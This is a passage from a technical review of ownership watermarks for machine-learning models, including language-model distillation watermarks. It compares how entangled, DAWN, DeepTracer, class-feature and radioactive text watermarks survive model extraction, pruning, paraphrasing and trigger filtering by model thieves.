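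The adversary now queries the network with ordinary inputs and trains a network of the same shape on the answers. Jia and colleagues obtain

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\sigma\big(0.96R(x_1)+0.54R(x_2)+0.54R(x_2)-1\big)$$

On ordinary inputs, the number inside $\sigma$ is $0.96x_1+1.08x_2-1$, which is close to the owner's. The two networks' outputs differ only in two thin wedges along the line $x_1+x_2=1$, which together cover about 3 percent of the possible inputs. But at $x_2=-1$, both terms containing $x_2$ are zero, leaving $0.96x_1-1$. This is at most $-0.04$, and $\sigma(-0.04)$ is about 0.49, so the copy outputs 0 and lacks the watermark, even though the adversary did not try to remove it.

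The watermark did not survive extraction, even though the unit that produces it, $R(x_2+2)$, is also active on every ordinary input and contributes to every ordinary answer. For $x_2$ between 0 and 1, $2R(x_2)-R(x_2+2)+2$ equals $R(x_2)$, so a network with the watermark and one without it give the same answers to ordinary queries. Training on those answers produces one of the many functions that fit them, and nothing in the training favours a function with the watermark.

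The two tasks tend to be more separate in larger networks. Jia and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a small white square in the corner as the trigger. Inputs with the trigger activated fewer units than ordinary digits did, and different ones.

### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues designed entangled watermarks so that the two tasks share features. The owner stamps inputs from one class with a mark such as the white square, labels them as a different class, the target, and trains the network to represent them much as it represents genuine members of the target class. A copy that learns to recognise the target class from the network's answers to ordinary inputs should then use features that the trigger inputs also have.

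The tool for this is the soft nearest neighbour loss, which measures how well groups of points are separated. For $N$ points $x_i$ with group labels $y_i$, it is

$$\text{SNNL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

The numerator adds up how close point $i$ is to the other members of its own group, and the denominator does the same for every point other than $i$. The temperature $T$ sets how quickly closeness falls off with distance. If the groups form separate clusters, almost all of a point's near neighbours belong to its own group, so the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If two groups of equal size are thoroughly mixed, the fraction is about one half and the loss is about $\log 2$, or 0.69.

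Here the two groups are the trigger inputs and the ordinary members of the target class, and the points are their activations in each layer $l$ of the network. The owner wants them mixed, so it trains the network to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}-\kappa\sum_{l}\text{SNNL}_l$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\kappa$ sets how much the mixing counts. The owner applies the second term only to batches that contain trigger inputs, which alternate with ordinary batches. The proportion matters. On the clothing images of Fashion MNIST, extraction could remove the watermark when there was more than three times as much ordinary data as trigger data, while a ratio below one clearly reduced accuracy.

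In the threat model, the adversary knows the owner's training inputs but not their labels, and extracts the model with those inputs or others from the same source. The adversary also knows the architecture and that the model has a watermark, but not the trigger or the settings. Jia and colleagues describe this as a powerful white-box adversary, although the extraction uses only the model's outputs. In the experiments, the owner's model labelled its own training inputs, and the adversary trained a copy on those labelled inputs. The table gives the watermark success rate, minus the rate for an unmarked model, for entangled watermarks and for conventional ones trained without the mixing term, with the spread after ±.

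| Data | Conventional: owner's model | Conventional: copy | Entangled: owner's model | Entangled: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.98 ± 0.03% | 0.31 ± 0.23% | 99.9 ± 0.11% | 65.68 ± 10.89% |
| Fashion MNIST | 98.76 ± 1.07% | 8.96 ± 8.28% | 87.83 ± 5.86% | 58.1 ± 12.95% |
| Fashion MNIST, deeper network | 75.6 ± 15.09% | 5.68 ± 11.78% | 94.24 ± 5.5% | 24.63 ± 17.99% |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 98.67 ± 0.94% | 3.55 ± 1.89% | 96.49 ± 2.18% | 41.65 ± 22.39% |
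| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 19.9 ± 15.48% | 7.83 ± 14.23% | 25.74 ± 8.67% | 18.74 ± 12.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 8.37 ± 13.44% | 8.31 ± 15.1% | 67.87 ± 10.97% | 21.55 ± 9.76% |

The conventional watermark almost disappears from copies of the digit classifier, which are still 98.79 percent accurate. Entanglement helps the watermark survive much better there and on Fashion MNIST, but it lowers the accuracy of the owner's model by an average of 0.81 percentage points across the datasets. The drop reached about 3 points for the deeper network, whose shortcut connections between layers make watermarked and ordinary examples harder to mix.

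The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker. The owner's model gives the prearranged answer to only about a quarter of the trigger inputs, so most of the weakness arises before extraction. The spreads of scores for entangled and conventional copies also overlap heavily. An entangled copy one spread below its average would score 6.4 percent, less than the average for conventional copies. Jia and colleagues calculate that an owner needs fewer than 100 queries to claim ownership with 95 percent confidence, but this applies to the average rates and would not hold for a copy that scored this low.

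These experiments cover several kinds of data and network, but in each one the adversary uses the owner's training inputs and architecture. They don't test photographs of other subjects, generated inputs, different architectures or repeated extraction, and they don't compare extraction from labels with extraction from full probabilities. These gaps matter because an adversary with worse data and less knowledge should make a less accurate copy, but could also copy less of the watermark.

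### Other queries and other architectures

In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested entangled watermarks and eight other schemes against more kinds of extraction. They used three sources of queries: real inputs with altered versions of them, public photographs (Knockoff), and generated pictures. For each source, they trained one copy on labels and another on full probabilities.

They also propose a scheme of their own, DeepTracer. The owner shrinks pictures from four classes, tiles them into one picture, and labels it with the class that an unmarked model considers least likely. Since every tile is an ordinary picture, the trigger inputs rely on features that the copy has to learn anyway. The owner then rehearses an extraction and keeps only trigger inputs that still work on the resulting copy. On Fashion MNIST, the results were as follows:

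| Queries | Answers | Entangled: copy's accuracy | Entangled: watermark | DeepTracer: copy's accuracy | DeepTracer: watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and altered inputs | Probabilities | 80.75% | 63.74% | 85.02% | 91.65% |
| Real and altered inputs | Labels | 83.58% | 56.96% | 80.69% | 86.90% |
| Public photographs | Probabilities | 49.08% | 0% | 87.16% | 100% |
| Public photographs | Labels | 38.62% | 0% | 64.57% | 100% |
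| Generated pictures | Probabilities | 29.36% | 0% | 70.03% | 100% |
| Generated pictures | Labels | 54.46% | 0% | 68.21% | 100% |

When the adversary's queries are close to the owner's data, the entangled watermark survives about as well as Jia and colleagues found. Its survival rate is zero with the other queries, but those copies are also poor. The owner's model was 86.33 percent accurate, so an adversary whose copy is 49 percent accurate has lost much of what made the model worth stealing. These results therefore don't show that an adversary can get a good copy without the watermark, though they do show that the survival rate for one source of queries is a poor guide to the rate for another.

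High figures can mislead too. On CIFAR-10, a copy of a DeepTracer model trained on labels for generated pictures gave the prearranged answer to 97.15 percent of trigger inputs, but it classified only 16.69 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. All of DeepTracer's trigger inputs have the same target class, so a broken classifier that put nearly everything into that class would score almost 100 percent without having copied anything. The unmarked models that Yang and colleagues use for comparison don't rule this out, because they are well trained. A better comparison would be an equally poor copy of an unmarked model.

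The same problem may explain an odd result for entangled watermarks on CIFAR-10. The marked model gave the prearranged answer to 19.44 percent of trigger inputs, while a copy made with real and altered inputs gave it to 79.75 percent. Yang and colleagues call a model stolen if it reaches 20 percent, so by their rule the owner would recognise the copy but not the original.

They tested different architectures only with their own scheme, on CIFAR-10 and with full probabilities. When the copy had the same architecture as the owner's model, 83.45 percent of trigger inputs worked. When the copy used a much deeper network, DenseNet161, only 42.30 percent did, although its accuracy was almost the same (83.30 percent, compared with 83.49 percent). An adversary could thus roughly halve the watermark success rate, with little loss of accuracy, by training a different kind of network. Jia and colleagues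 assume that the adversary knows and reuses the owner's architecture, which may make the test easier for the owner.

Changing the queries had the opposite effect. When the adversary sent photographs from three other collections instead of CIFAR-10, more than 99 percent of trigger inputs worked on the copy. Yang and colleagues suggest that the copy learns more of the features that make up the trigger inputs when the pictures are more varied. Extracting a second copy from the first didn't help the adversary much either, since between 89.30 and 100 percent of trigger inputs still worked on it across four combinations of attack and architecture.

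### Marking the answers instead of the model

In 2019, Szyller and colleagues instead put the watermark in the model's answers, since a copy may learn only from those. Their system, DAWN, sits between the owner's model and its customers and gives a wrong answer to a tiny share of queries. An adversary that trains a copy on the answers also trains it on the wrong ones, and the queries that received them then serve as the trigger inputs.

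DAWN chooses which answers to alter by hashing each query with a secret key, which gives a number that looks random to anyone without the key. If the first half of the number falls below a cut-off, DAWN uses the second half to shuffle the probabilities of the most likely classes. The same query always gets the same answer, so repeating it doesn't reveal whether the answer was altered. Customers send different queries, so each receives a different watermark, which lets the owner identify the customer whose queries produced the copy.

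For a ten-class model that an adversary could extract with 25,600 queries, the owner needs to return 109 wrong answers, or 0.43 percent of the total. That is enough to make a false match extremely unlikely even with a million customers. DAWN cannot distinguish adversaries from honest customers, so everyone gets wrong answers at this rate.

Szyller and colleagues tested two kinds of extraction. In the first, the adversary used mostly synthetic inputs, received only labels and trained small networks. The copies gave the prearranged wrong answer to 71 to 100 percent of trigger inputs. In the second, the adversary used public photographs, received full probabilities and trained large networks, and the copies gave the prearranged answer to 94 to 100 percent. All these rates are well above the 50 percent that the ownership test requires. The two attacks differ in the inputs used, the outputs the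 adversary received and the size of the networks, so the results don't show which difference accounts for the lower rate of 71 percent.

DAWN assumes that the adversary accepts every answer as correct. An adversary with a decent classifier of its own could discard answers that look wrong, though it would also lose some correct ones. Repeated extraction is a more serious weakness. Szyller and colleagues found that an adversary with unlimited natural data can train a second copy on the first one's answers and remove the watermark without losing accuracy. The first copy has memorised a hundred or so exceptions, and fresh queries are unlikely to include them, much as ordinary queries never include $x_2=-1$ in the two-input example.

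DAWN's trigger inputs come from the adversary's own queries, so they look ordinary, but the adversary has a record of all of them. It can refuse any query in that record, so Szyller and colleagues suggest testing with slightly noisy versions of the triggers. Because DAWN changes the model's answers rather than its weights, an adversary that steals the weights gets a model with no watermark.

### Language models and distillation

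The owner of a language model can mark its answers with a text watermark instead of making some of them wrong. If the model favours certain words in everything it writes, a copy trained on that text may learn the same preference, which the owner can then look for. Distillation can therefore turn a text watermark into a model watermark, and researchers call a text watermark with this property "radioactive".

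Before each new token, the best-known scheme uses a keyed hash of the last few tokens to select a "green" part of the vocabulary, often half of it. It then adds the same bonus to the model's score for each green token. The green part changes with the preceding tokens, so the preference is hard to notice without the key.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets out what an owner would want from such a mark. For some small $\epsilon$, a copy trained on marked answers should test positive with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, and a copy trained on unmarked answers should do so with probability at most $\epsilon$. The mark should also lower the accuracy of the owner's model and of the copy by at most $\epsilon$ each. The copy's accuracy matters even if the owner doesn't care how well the copy works, because an adversary whose copy performs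 badly has a reason to look for the cause.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, argue that adding the same bonus to every green token wastes quality. Making a model choose an implausible word damages the text, and the copy learns little from it. They use a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown copy, to estimate which tokens would teach the preference best. If the proxy gives token $t$ the probability $q_t$ and $S$ is the set of green tokens, the owner adds to the score of $t$ a multiple of

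$$\Delta_t=q_t\big(\mathbb{1}[t\in S]-L\big),\qquad L=\sum_{i\in S}q_i$$

where $\mathbb{1}[t\in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other. $L$ is the proxy's total probability of choosing a green token, and $\Delta_t$ is the rate at which $L$ rises when the proxy's score for $t$ rises. Suppose that the proxy gives two green tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and a third, non-green token 0.4. Then $L$ is 0.6, and the three adjustments are $+0.20$, $+0.04$ and $-0.24$. The older scheme would have given both green tokens the same bonus.

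The formula is approximate because it leaves out how training on one token changes the scores of others. Including those changes would require a separate calculation for every token in the vocabulary. Xu, Robey and colleagues prove that the formula is exact if training changes only the proxy's last layer.

To test a suspect model, the owner gives it $n$ unfinished passages and measures the share $g$ of green tokens among its continuations. An unrelated model should choose green tokens at the base rate $\gamma$, which is one half in these experiments. The probability that it would reach $g$ by chance is at most

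$$p=e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

If a copy chooses green tokens 51 percent of the time, 10,000 passages give a $p$ of 0.14, which is weak evidence, but 50,000 give 0.00005. The owner can therefore detect even a very slight preference with enough queries. The test also requires the service to continue a half-finished answer, which not every interface allows.

The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the owner's model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy. The copy was either the same Qwen model or a Llama model of similar size. Xu, Robey and colleagues distilled answers to 7,473 school mathematics problems and 8,192 conversation prompts. For 674 programming tasks, they used two similar Qwen models. At the same accuracy on the mathematics problems, the new method lowered the $p$-value from 0.09 to 0.01.

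They then trained 100 copies on marked mathematics answers and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic setting, the copy differed from the proxy, and the owner could only query it, using text the copy had not trained on. With the threshold set so that no unmarked copy tested positive, the new method detected 55 percent of marked copies and the older one 24 percent. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent.

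At the strength used in that experiment, the owner's model solved 67 percent of the problems, compared with about 80 percent at a weaker setting. Few companies would accept such a loss for all their customers. Xu, Robey and colleagues propose marking only the answers sent to customers suspected of distillation. The copy may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked text, and the signal faded as the marked share fell. They also varied how the adversary trains the copy, including updating all its parameters instead of a small added set, and the new method still did better than the older one. They did not test an adversary who rewords the answers before training.

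Other watermarks transfer with much less loss of quality. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) distilled a 14-billion-parameter model into a 3-billion-parameter one, using reasoning about mathematics problems and three "distortion-free" watermarks, which keep each token's usual probability when averaged over all possible keys. But the owner uses only one or two fixed keys, so the same few preceding tokens always favour the same continuations, and the copy can learn this. All three watermarks transferred. The copies solved between 75.2 and 79.9 percent of a set of school problems, compared with 75.5 percent for a copy trained on unmarked text and 64.5 percent before distillation. *Watermark Basins* (2026) also found, with 100 copies per setting, that training on marked text was about as useful as training on clean text.

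Sander and colleagues found strong evidence of transfer in that experiment, with a $p$-value of $3.7\times10^{-110}$ for TextSeal, by feeding the copy the same text it had trained on and recording its most likely token at each position. To run this test, an owner would have to work out which of its model's logged outputs the adversary used, and would need token-by-token predictions from the copy. Xu, Robey and colleagues ran this kind of test too and treat it as an upper bound on what an owner could detect in practice. The TextSeal $p$-value therefore can't be compared with their 55 percent to decide which watermark is better.

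*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark against an adversary that has stolen a model's weights and distils them into another model to hide their origin. The stolen models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, and the watermark depends on which subnetworks are active. Each copy is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and no such subnetworks, but the owner's test still detected 79.2 percent of texts from the copy of one stolen model and 81.1 percent from the copy of another. For copies of unmarked models, the rates were 1.4 and 1.3 percent. The adversary followed a standard training recipe and didn't adapt it to the watermark.

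An adversary with stolen weights can also train a copy on the full probabilities of every token. *MarkTune* (2025) tested this on a copy of the same architecture and size, and the detection rate fell only from 98.2 to 91.6 percent. It did not test smaller copies, although a common reason to distil a model is to get a cheaper one.

These results are all measurements on particular pairs of models, and guarantees have been harder to get. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) places a message in a classifier's probabilities and in the numerical summaries that some services return, then tests whether a copy's measured imitation error guarantees that the message survives. The resulting bounds did not guarantee survival for any of the copies trained to match the probabilities.

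Paraphrasing is probably the most obvious attack on watermarks in word choice. An adversary can have another model reword the answers before training on them, which keeps the knowledge but replaces many of the tokens that carry the signal. *Asking Back* (2026) cites recent work in which paraphrasing removed such watermarks, and proposes marking the model's habits of interacting with users instead. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the source and 63 copies, these habits transferred with a relative fidelity of 88.9 percent to copies built on Gemma, 80.9 percent to those built on OLMo and 45.2 percent to those built on Qwen. The adversary's choice of starting model therefore matters a great deal, as the choice of architecture did for DeepTracer.

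## Why passing one test says little about the other

Trigger inputs that share features with ordinary inputs can help a watermark survive extraction. To escape outlier detection, though, the triggers must match ordinary inputs in every feature the detector measures. The triggers of entangled watermarks share many features with ordinary inputs but still stand out in at least one. These watermarks often survive extraction, yet simple detectors catch more than 90 percent of their triggers.

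### Four combinations

Entangled watermarks thus survive model extraction, but outlier detection catches them. The older abstract patterns fail both tests. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, distilled classifiers that carried such patterns, using 20 training runs. With a threshold that gave false positives on at most 5 percent of unmarked classifiers, the ownership test identified only 20 percent of the copies. Hitaj and Mancini's detectors also caught most such patterns.

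A watermark can also be lost in extraction even when its triggers are undetectable. *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking* (2023) builds a watermark on a message authentication code, a short string that only someone with a secret key can compute for a given message. For example, an owner could hide a 64-bit code in the last bits of 64 pixels and have the model give a prearranged answer only if the code matches the rest of the picture. An ordinary picture passes this check with a probability of $2^{-64}$. The model therefore answers ordinary queries as an unmarked model would, and those answers give a copy trained on them no information about the watermark. A filter would struggle to detect the triggers because the change is invisible and, without the key, the code looks as random as the last bits of a noisy photograph.

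That example is hypothetical, but WaNet, a backdoor that warps images almost imperceptibly, may be a real one. In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that WaNet transfers poorly to extracted copies, but they did not run a detector on its triggers.

Owners want a watermark that both survives extraction and evades outlier detection. Xiao and colleagues' scheme comes close. About 91 percent of its triggers still worked on an extracted copy of a photograph classifier, and the better of two detectors did only modestly better than guessing.

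### The argument for overlap

Many designers now try to make trigger inputs overlap with ordinary data. Hu and colleagues give a formal argument for this, using mutual information. $I(A;B)$ measures how much one variable reveals about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. Let $X$ and $Y$ be ordinary inputs and their labels, $X_w$ and $Y_w$ the trigger inputs and their prearranged answers, and $S(x)$ the model's internal representation of an input $x$. The argument then runs as follows:

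1. Training a watermark into a model raises a lower bound on $I(S(X);Y)+\lambda I(S(X_w);Y_w)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight the owner gives the watermark. The representation comes to carry information about both tasks.
2. An adversary who wants to remove the watermark has to make $I(S(X_w);Y_w)$ as small as possible while keeping $I(S(X);Y)$ near its maximum.
3. If no trigger input could ever occur as an ordinary input, some representation achieves both perfectly. One can take the best representation for ordinary inputs and send every trigger input to the same point. Nothing changes for ordinary inputs, and the triggers' representation no longer reveals anything about their answers.
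4. An owner who wants removal to be costly should therefore choose triggers that overlap with ordinary data.

The third step proves that a clean model exists, but not that an adversary without the key can find it. The same argument applies to entangled watermarks. Ordinary pictures of clothes don't have the owner's mark stamped on them, so a perfectly accurate model without the watermark exists there too, yet most of the triggers survived extraction on that dataset. Whether a trigger could occur naturally seems to matter less than whether the trained network uses the same features for it as for ordinary inputs.

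Xiao and colleagues measure this second kind of overlap. In each layer, they average the representations of trigger inputs and of ordinary inputs separately, then compute the cosine similarity between the two averages. Their measure is the lowest similarity across the layers. In their experiments with several backdoors, the success rate on extracted copies dropped sharply once this measure fell below 0.3. Even a plain sticker survived extraction when the measure was high enough.

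Overlap doesn't fully predict the result of either test. In one version of the watermark, with an overlap of 0.85, 73 percent of the triggers worked on the copy, compared with 91 percent in a version with an overlap of 0.75. An overlap of 0.75 also leaves an angle of 41 degrees between the two groups' averages, so a detector may still be able to separate the groups.

### When overlap goes too far

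Hu and colleagues also argue that overlap has a price if the owner can see only the winning label. Let $\hat Y$ be that label, $C$ the number of classes, and $Y_{\text{sem}}$ the correct class of the picture. If the prearranged answers are independent of the correct classes, then

$$I(\hat Y;Y_w\mid Y_{\text{sem}})\le H(\hat Y\mid Y_{\text{sem}})=H(\hat Y)-I(\hat Y;Y_{\text{sem}})\le \log C-I(\hat Y;Y_{\text{sem}})$$

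where $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable. With ten equally common classes, a label can carry at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. A model that always names the correct class uses all of them, which leaves nothing for the watermark. In plainer terms, the model cannot call a picture of a cat both "cat" and "ship".

This bound concerns inputs for which one label must serve both purposes. The labels of a few hundred trigger inputs need not affect the network's answers to other inputs, so the bound alone doesn't explain why overlapping watermarks lower accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Jia and colleagues explain the drop more directly. A handwritten "1" with a small square in the corner is nearly identical to an ordinary "1". If training forces the network to represent it like a "9", the network may confuse ordinary ones and nines.

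The loss of accuracy can be large. In Hu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an unmarked classifier was 94.6 percent accurate and one watermarked with abstract patterns was 94.1 percent accurate. Entangled watermarks lowered accuracy to 91.5 percent, and MEA-Defender, a later scheme that also uses entanglement, lowered it to 76.9 percent. But the ownership test detected 80 percent of distilled copies with entangled watermarks and all of those with MEA-Defender.

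But using ordinary pictures as triggers doesn't by itself provide this protection. Hu and colleagues rotated 250 pictures from one class and trained the model to give them all the same wrong label. Accuracy fell by 11 points, and further training on ordinary data still cut the watermark success rate from 95 to 10 percent, about the rate of an unmarked model. When they gave each picture a random label instead, accuracy fell by only 2 points, but the watermark was almost as easy to remove.

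Too much overlap can also make unmarked models match the watermark. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a horizontal line near the top of a "1" makes it look like a "7". If "7" is the prearranged answer, any competent classifier may give it. The owner needs inputs that a marked model represents like the target class but an unmarked model does not.

*Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image* (2023) aims for a middle position. It makes all its triggers from variations on one picture from outside the task, and they lie close to the ordinary data but slightly apart from it. Hu and colleagues' scheme, TOPMark, instead leaves the top label unchanged and puts the watermark in the probabilities of the other classes. It lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points, and the ownership test recognised 99.5 percent of attacked image classifiers on average. But the scheme needs a service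 that returns several probabilities, and the adversary who runs the service can return only the label.

### One attack after another

An adversary doesn't have to choose between these attacks. It can extract a copy, modify the copy to weaken whatever is left of the watermark, and then screen the queries that reach it. Separate tests leave the combined result open. Suppose that a share $p$ of the triggers works on the copy and that the filter catches a share $q$. The share that works and also gets past the filter lies somewhere in the range

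$$\max(0,\;p-q)\quad\text{to}\quad\min(p,\;1-q)$$

If $p$ is 60 percent and $q$ is 40 percent, that range runs from 20 to 60 percent. For entangled watermarks on clothing images, $p$ is about 58 percent and $q$ about 93 percent with the weaker detector, so at most 7 percent of the triggers can still help the owner. If the filter caught working triggers as often as the rest, the figure would be 4 percent. It could well be higher, because the triggers that the copy represents most like ordinary clothes are probably the most likely both to work and to get past the filter. Jia and colleagues describe the filter as running on an extracted copy, but report only how many triggers it caught and how much it reduced accuracy.

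Jia and colleagues tested one sequence in full, in which they extracted a copy of the model, pruned it and trained it further. In the case most favourable to the adversary, about 20 percent of the triggers still worked before the copy lost much accuracy, and they consider that enough to claim ownership. But the adversary used data labelled by the owner's marked model. The researchers acknowledge that such labels carry information about the watermark, so the further training partly restored what the adversary was trying to remove.

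Xiao and colleagues instead give the adversary some clean data. In their ownership game, the owner embeds the watermark and deposits a dated record of it. The adversary then obtains a copy of the model, by extraction or by taking the weights, tries to remove the watermark, and offers the copy as a service. The owner sends test queries only after the copy is in service.

In the extraction test, the adversary may send 25,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, or 5,000 to a classifier for ImageNette, a smaller collection of larger photographs. It has 2,500 correctly labelled pictures from the CIFAR-10 training data (5 percent) or about 950 from ImageNette's (10 percent), and uses public pictures from elsewhere for the remaining queries. Its copy has the same architecture as the original. The adversary doesn't know the triggers, but its removal attack exploits the fact that most existing schemes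 make triggers by altering ordinary inputs and giving them new labels.

Xiao and colleagues report that this attack lowered the success rates of existing watermarks by at least 88.79 percent on models whose weights the adversary had taken directly. They also ran the attack on extracted copies, and the table compares the watermark success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Watermark | Original model | Extraction only | Removal only | Extraction, then removal |
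|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 99.88% | 99.65% | 8.75% | 5.88% |
| MEA-Defender | 96.50% | 99.20% | 7.64% | 4.76% |
| Class-feature | 100% | 91.20% | 94.72% | 65.60% |

An owner who looked only at extraction would prefer either of the first two watermarks to the third. Both are useless after removal, because an unmarked model gives the prearranged answer to 17.53 percent of the entangled triggers, more than the attacked copies do. The removal step lowered the accuracy of the extracted copy with entangled watermarks by less than one point.

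Extraction may also weaken a watermark in ways that its success rate doesn't measure. Xiao and colleagues tried eight older removal methods as well. Three of them pushed the entangled watermark's success rate below the unmarked rate on the extracted copy, but only one of those three did so on the original model. Before removal, the watermark's success rate was almost the same on both models.

### The class-feature watermark

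The class-feature watermark in the last row doesn't alter ordinary pictures. For CIFAR-10, the owner takes 150 photographs from ten classes outside the task and trains the model to treat them as a single class. The removal attack therefore has no pair of nearly identical pictures with different labels to exploit. The owner also trains the model to represent these photographs somewhat like ordinary ones, so that the watermark survives extraction, and to keep their representations close together, so that later changes to the copy move them as a group.

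If the group moves, many of its members may end up with the same wrong label. The ownership test therefore counts either the prearranged label or the label to which the group tends to drift. Xiao and colleagues report that, by this count, at least 70.15 percent of triggers still worked after extraction and removal across image, text and sound classifiers, though their detailed results include a lower figure of 64.67 percent for a 20-class version of the photograph task. Counting only the prearranged label gives between 56.00 and 73.45 percent.

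These rates remain far above those of unmarked models, which reached at most about 15 percent even with two labels counted. But the second label gives the owner some choice. Xiao and colleagues argue that the owner can predict that label from the model's representations. An owner who instead picked the most common label after seeing the results would find apparent evidence too easily.

The triggers come from outside the task, which could make them detectable as outliers. Xiao and colleagues tested this with 1,200 queries and the same two detectors that Jia and colleagues had used, again on the last hidden layer. The highest AUC was 0.66. The detectors had to flag inputs that lay unusually close together, rather than far from everything else, so an adversary who flagged only isolated inputs would tend to miss the triggers.

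Xiao and colleagues tested screening on the original model and an extracted copy. They tested removal on an extracted copy too, but didn't test screening on an extracted copy that had gone through removal. They also didn't try a detector trained on photographs from outside the task, which an adversary who knew the scheme could easily collect.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Hu and colleagues tested the class-feature watermark against an adversary with 20 percent of the training data. The ownership test identified every copy made by distillation, but after pruning followed by further training, it identified 55, 85 and 0 percent of the copies on three image datasets. In an earlier test by Xiao and colleagues, their watermark survived this type of attack, but the attack cut the extracted copy's accuracy from 89 to 67 percent, so the result is weak evidence that the watermark would survive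 an attack that leaves the copy usable.

### Stating the order and the combination

A threat model can be precise about who moves first and still leave out combined attacks. In Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, the owner first commits to a watermark, and the adversary then sees the marked model and decides what share $k$ of its neurons to prune. Pruning lowers the watermark success rate from $W_0$ to roughly $W_0e^{-ak}$, where $a$ measures how well the adversary targets the right neurons. If $\beta$ is the value it places on a lower success rate and $c$ is the cost of pruning, including lost accuracy, its best choice is

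$$k^*=\frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{\beta W_0a}{c}$$

as long as the fraction is greater than 1. The formula covers pruning alone. Now let the adversary also run a filter that catches a share $q$ of the triggers, whether or not they work. This replaces $W_0$ with $(1-q)W_0$, so the best amount of pruning falls by $\frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{1}{1-q}$. With a good enough filter, the adversary needn't prune at all. Extraction would change $W_0$ and $a$ as well, because the adversary would be pruning a different model.

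A threat model should list which steps the adversary may take and in what orders. Xiao and colleagues test extraction followed by removal, but an adversary with stolen weights could also weaken the watermark first and then distil the resulting model. For each step, the evaluator has to state what data the adversary uses and which model labelled it. The filter should be fitted to the final copy, because extraction and removal change the activations the filter relies on.

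The tolerated loss of accuracy should apply to the whole sequence. A limit of 2 points per step allows a loss of 6 points over three steps, which may be more than the adversary would accept. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, extraction lowered the class-feature model's accuracy by about 4 points, and removal lowered it by less than half a point more. A filter that then lowered it by another 7 points would probably make the total loss too large, even if the loss from each step looked acceptable when tested alone. The evaluator should also run the ownership test at the end of the sequence, with the filter on, and count the triggers that still get their prearranged answers.

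## What the adversary is assumed to know

The adversary plans extraction, retraining and filtering around what it knows about the watermark. Knowledge that helps with filtering doesn't always help with extraction. Boenisch ranks this knowledge from the fact that a watermark exists, through the model's weights, the scheme and some of the training data, to part of the key.

### From the existence of a watermark to part of the key

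Knowing that a watermark exists gives the adversary a reason to filter queries, and a general-purpose detector such as Local Outlier Factor requires no further knowledge. This knowledge adds almost nothing to extraction, which can remove a watermark even if the adversary doesn't know about it. Boenisch expects this knowledge alone to make little difference, but an adversary can assume that every valuable model has a watermark and then try to learn more. Boenisch cites methods that find planted backdoors, and work by Wang and Kerschbaum showing that some marks stored in the weights noticeably change the weights' statistics. A threat model should therefore state whether the adversary may investigate the stolen copy or must rely on what it knew at the time of the theft.

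An adversary with the weights can fit its outlier detector to the activations of the copy's hidden layers, where the detectors tested by Jia and colleagues did better than on the images themselves. It already has a working model, so it would use extraction only to remove the watermark. It can send unlimited queries to its own copy, read every output probability and reuse the architecture. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) points out that systems that detect extraction from a customer's queries are no help here, because the owner never sees these queries.

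An adversary that knows the scheme can make imitation triggers and train a detector on them. Lee and colleagues built a filter that doesn't use this knowledge. For each class, an autoencoder (a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it) learns from ordinary pictures, and the filter flags any input that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. On an equal mix of CIFAR-10 photographs and abstract patterns, the filter was 67.5 percent accurate. Its cut-off was set to allow very few false alarms, so it probably caught only about 35 percent of the patterns. Hitaj and Mancini's detectors, trained on other abstract images, were 93 to 96 percent accurate against the same kind of trigger. The two studies used different networks and photographs, so knowledge of the scheme may explain only part of the gap. An adversary extracting the model can also give its imitation triggers wrong labels and add them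 to the copy's training data.

Training data, or other data from the same source, helps the adversary calibrate its filter. Lee and colleagues' filter recognised triggers with added content, such as lettering, with 98.62 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 79.60 percent on TinyImageNet, where it had as few as 25 pictures per class to learn from. The same data improves an extracted copy, but it also helped entangled watermarks survive. Correct labels from an independent source are more useful for removing the watermark.

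How much an adversary gains from knowing part of the key depends on how the owner made the key. If the key consists of a hundred abstract patterns with random labels, an adversary that learns thirty of them knows nothing about the other seventy. If every trigger has the same white square in the corner, one trigger reveals the mark they all share. Jia and colleagues accept that their watermark fails against an adversary that knows the mark and the settings. Such an adversary could refuse every picture with the mark, train the copy to represent marked pictures differently, or teach it their correct labels.

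An adversary may also have a "stronger" item on Boenisch's list without the "weaker" ones. For example, the adversary in Jia and colleagues' main experiments knows the owner's training inputs but not the weights or the trigger. A threat model should therefore list each item separately instead of giving a single level.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and what the adversary has observed

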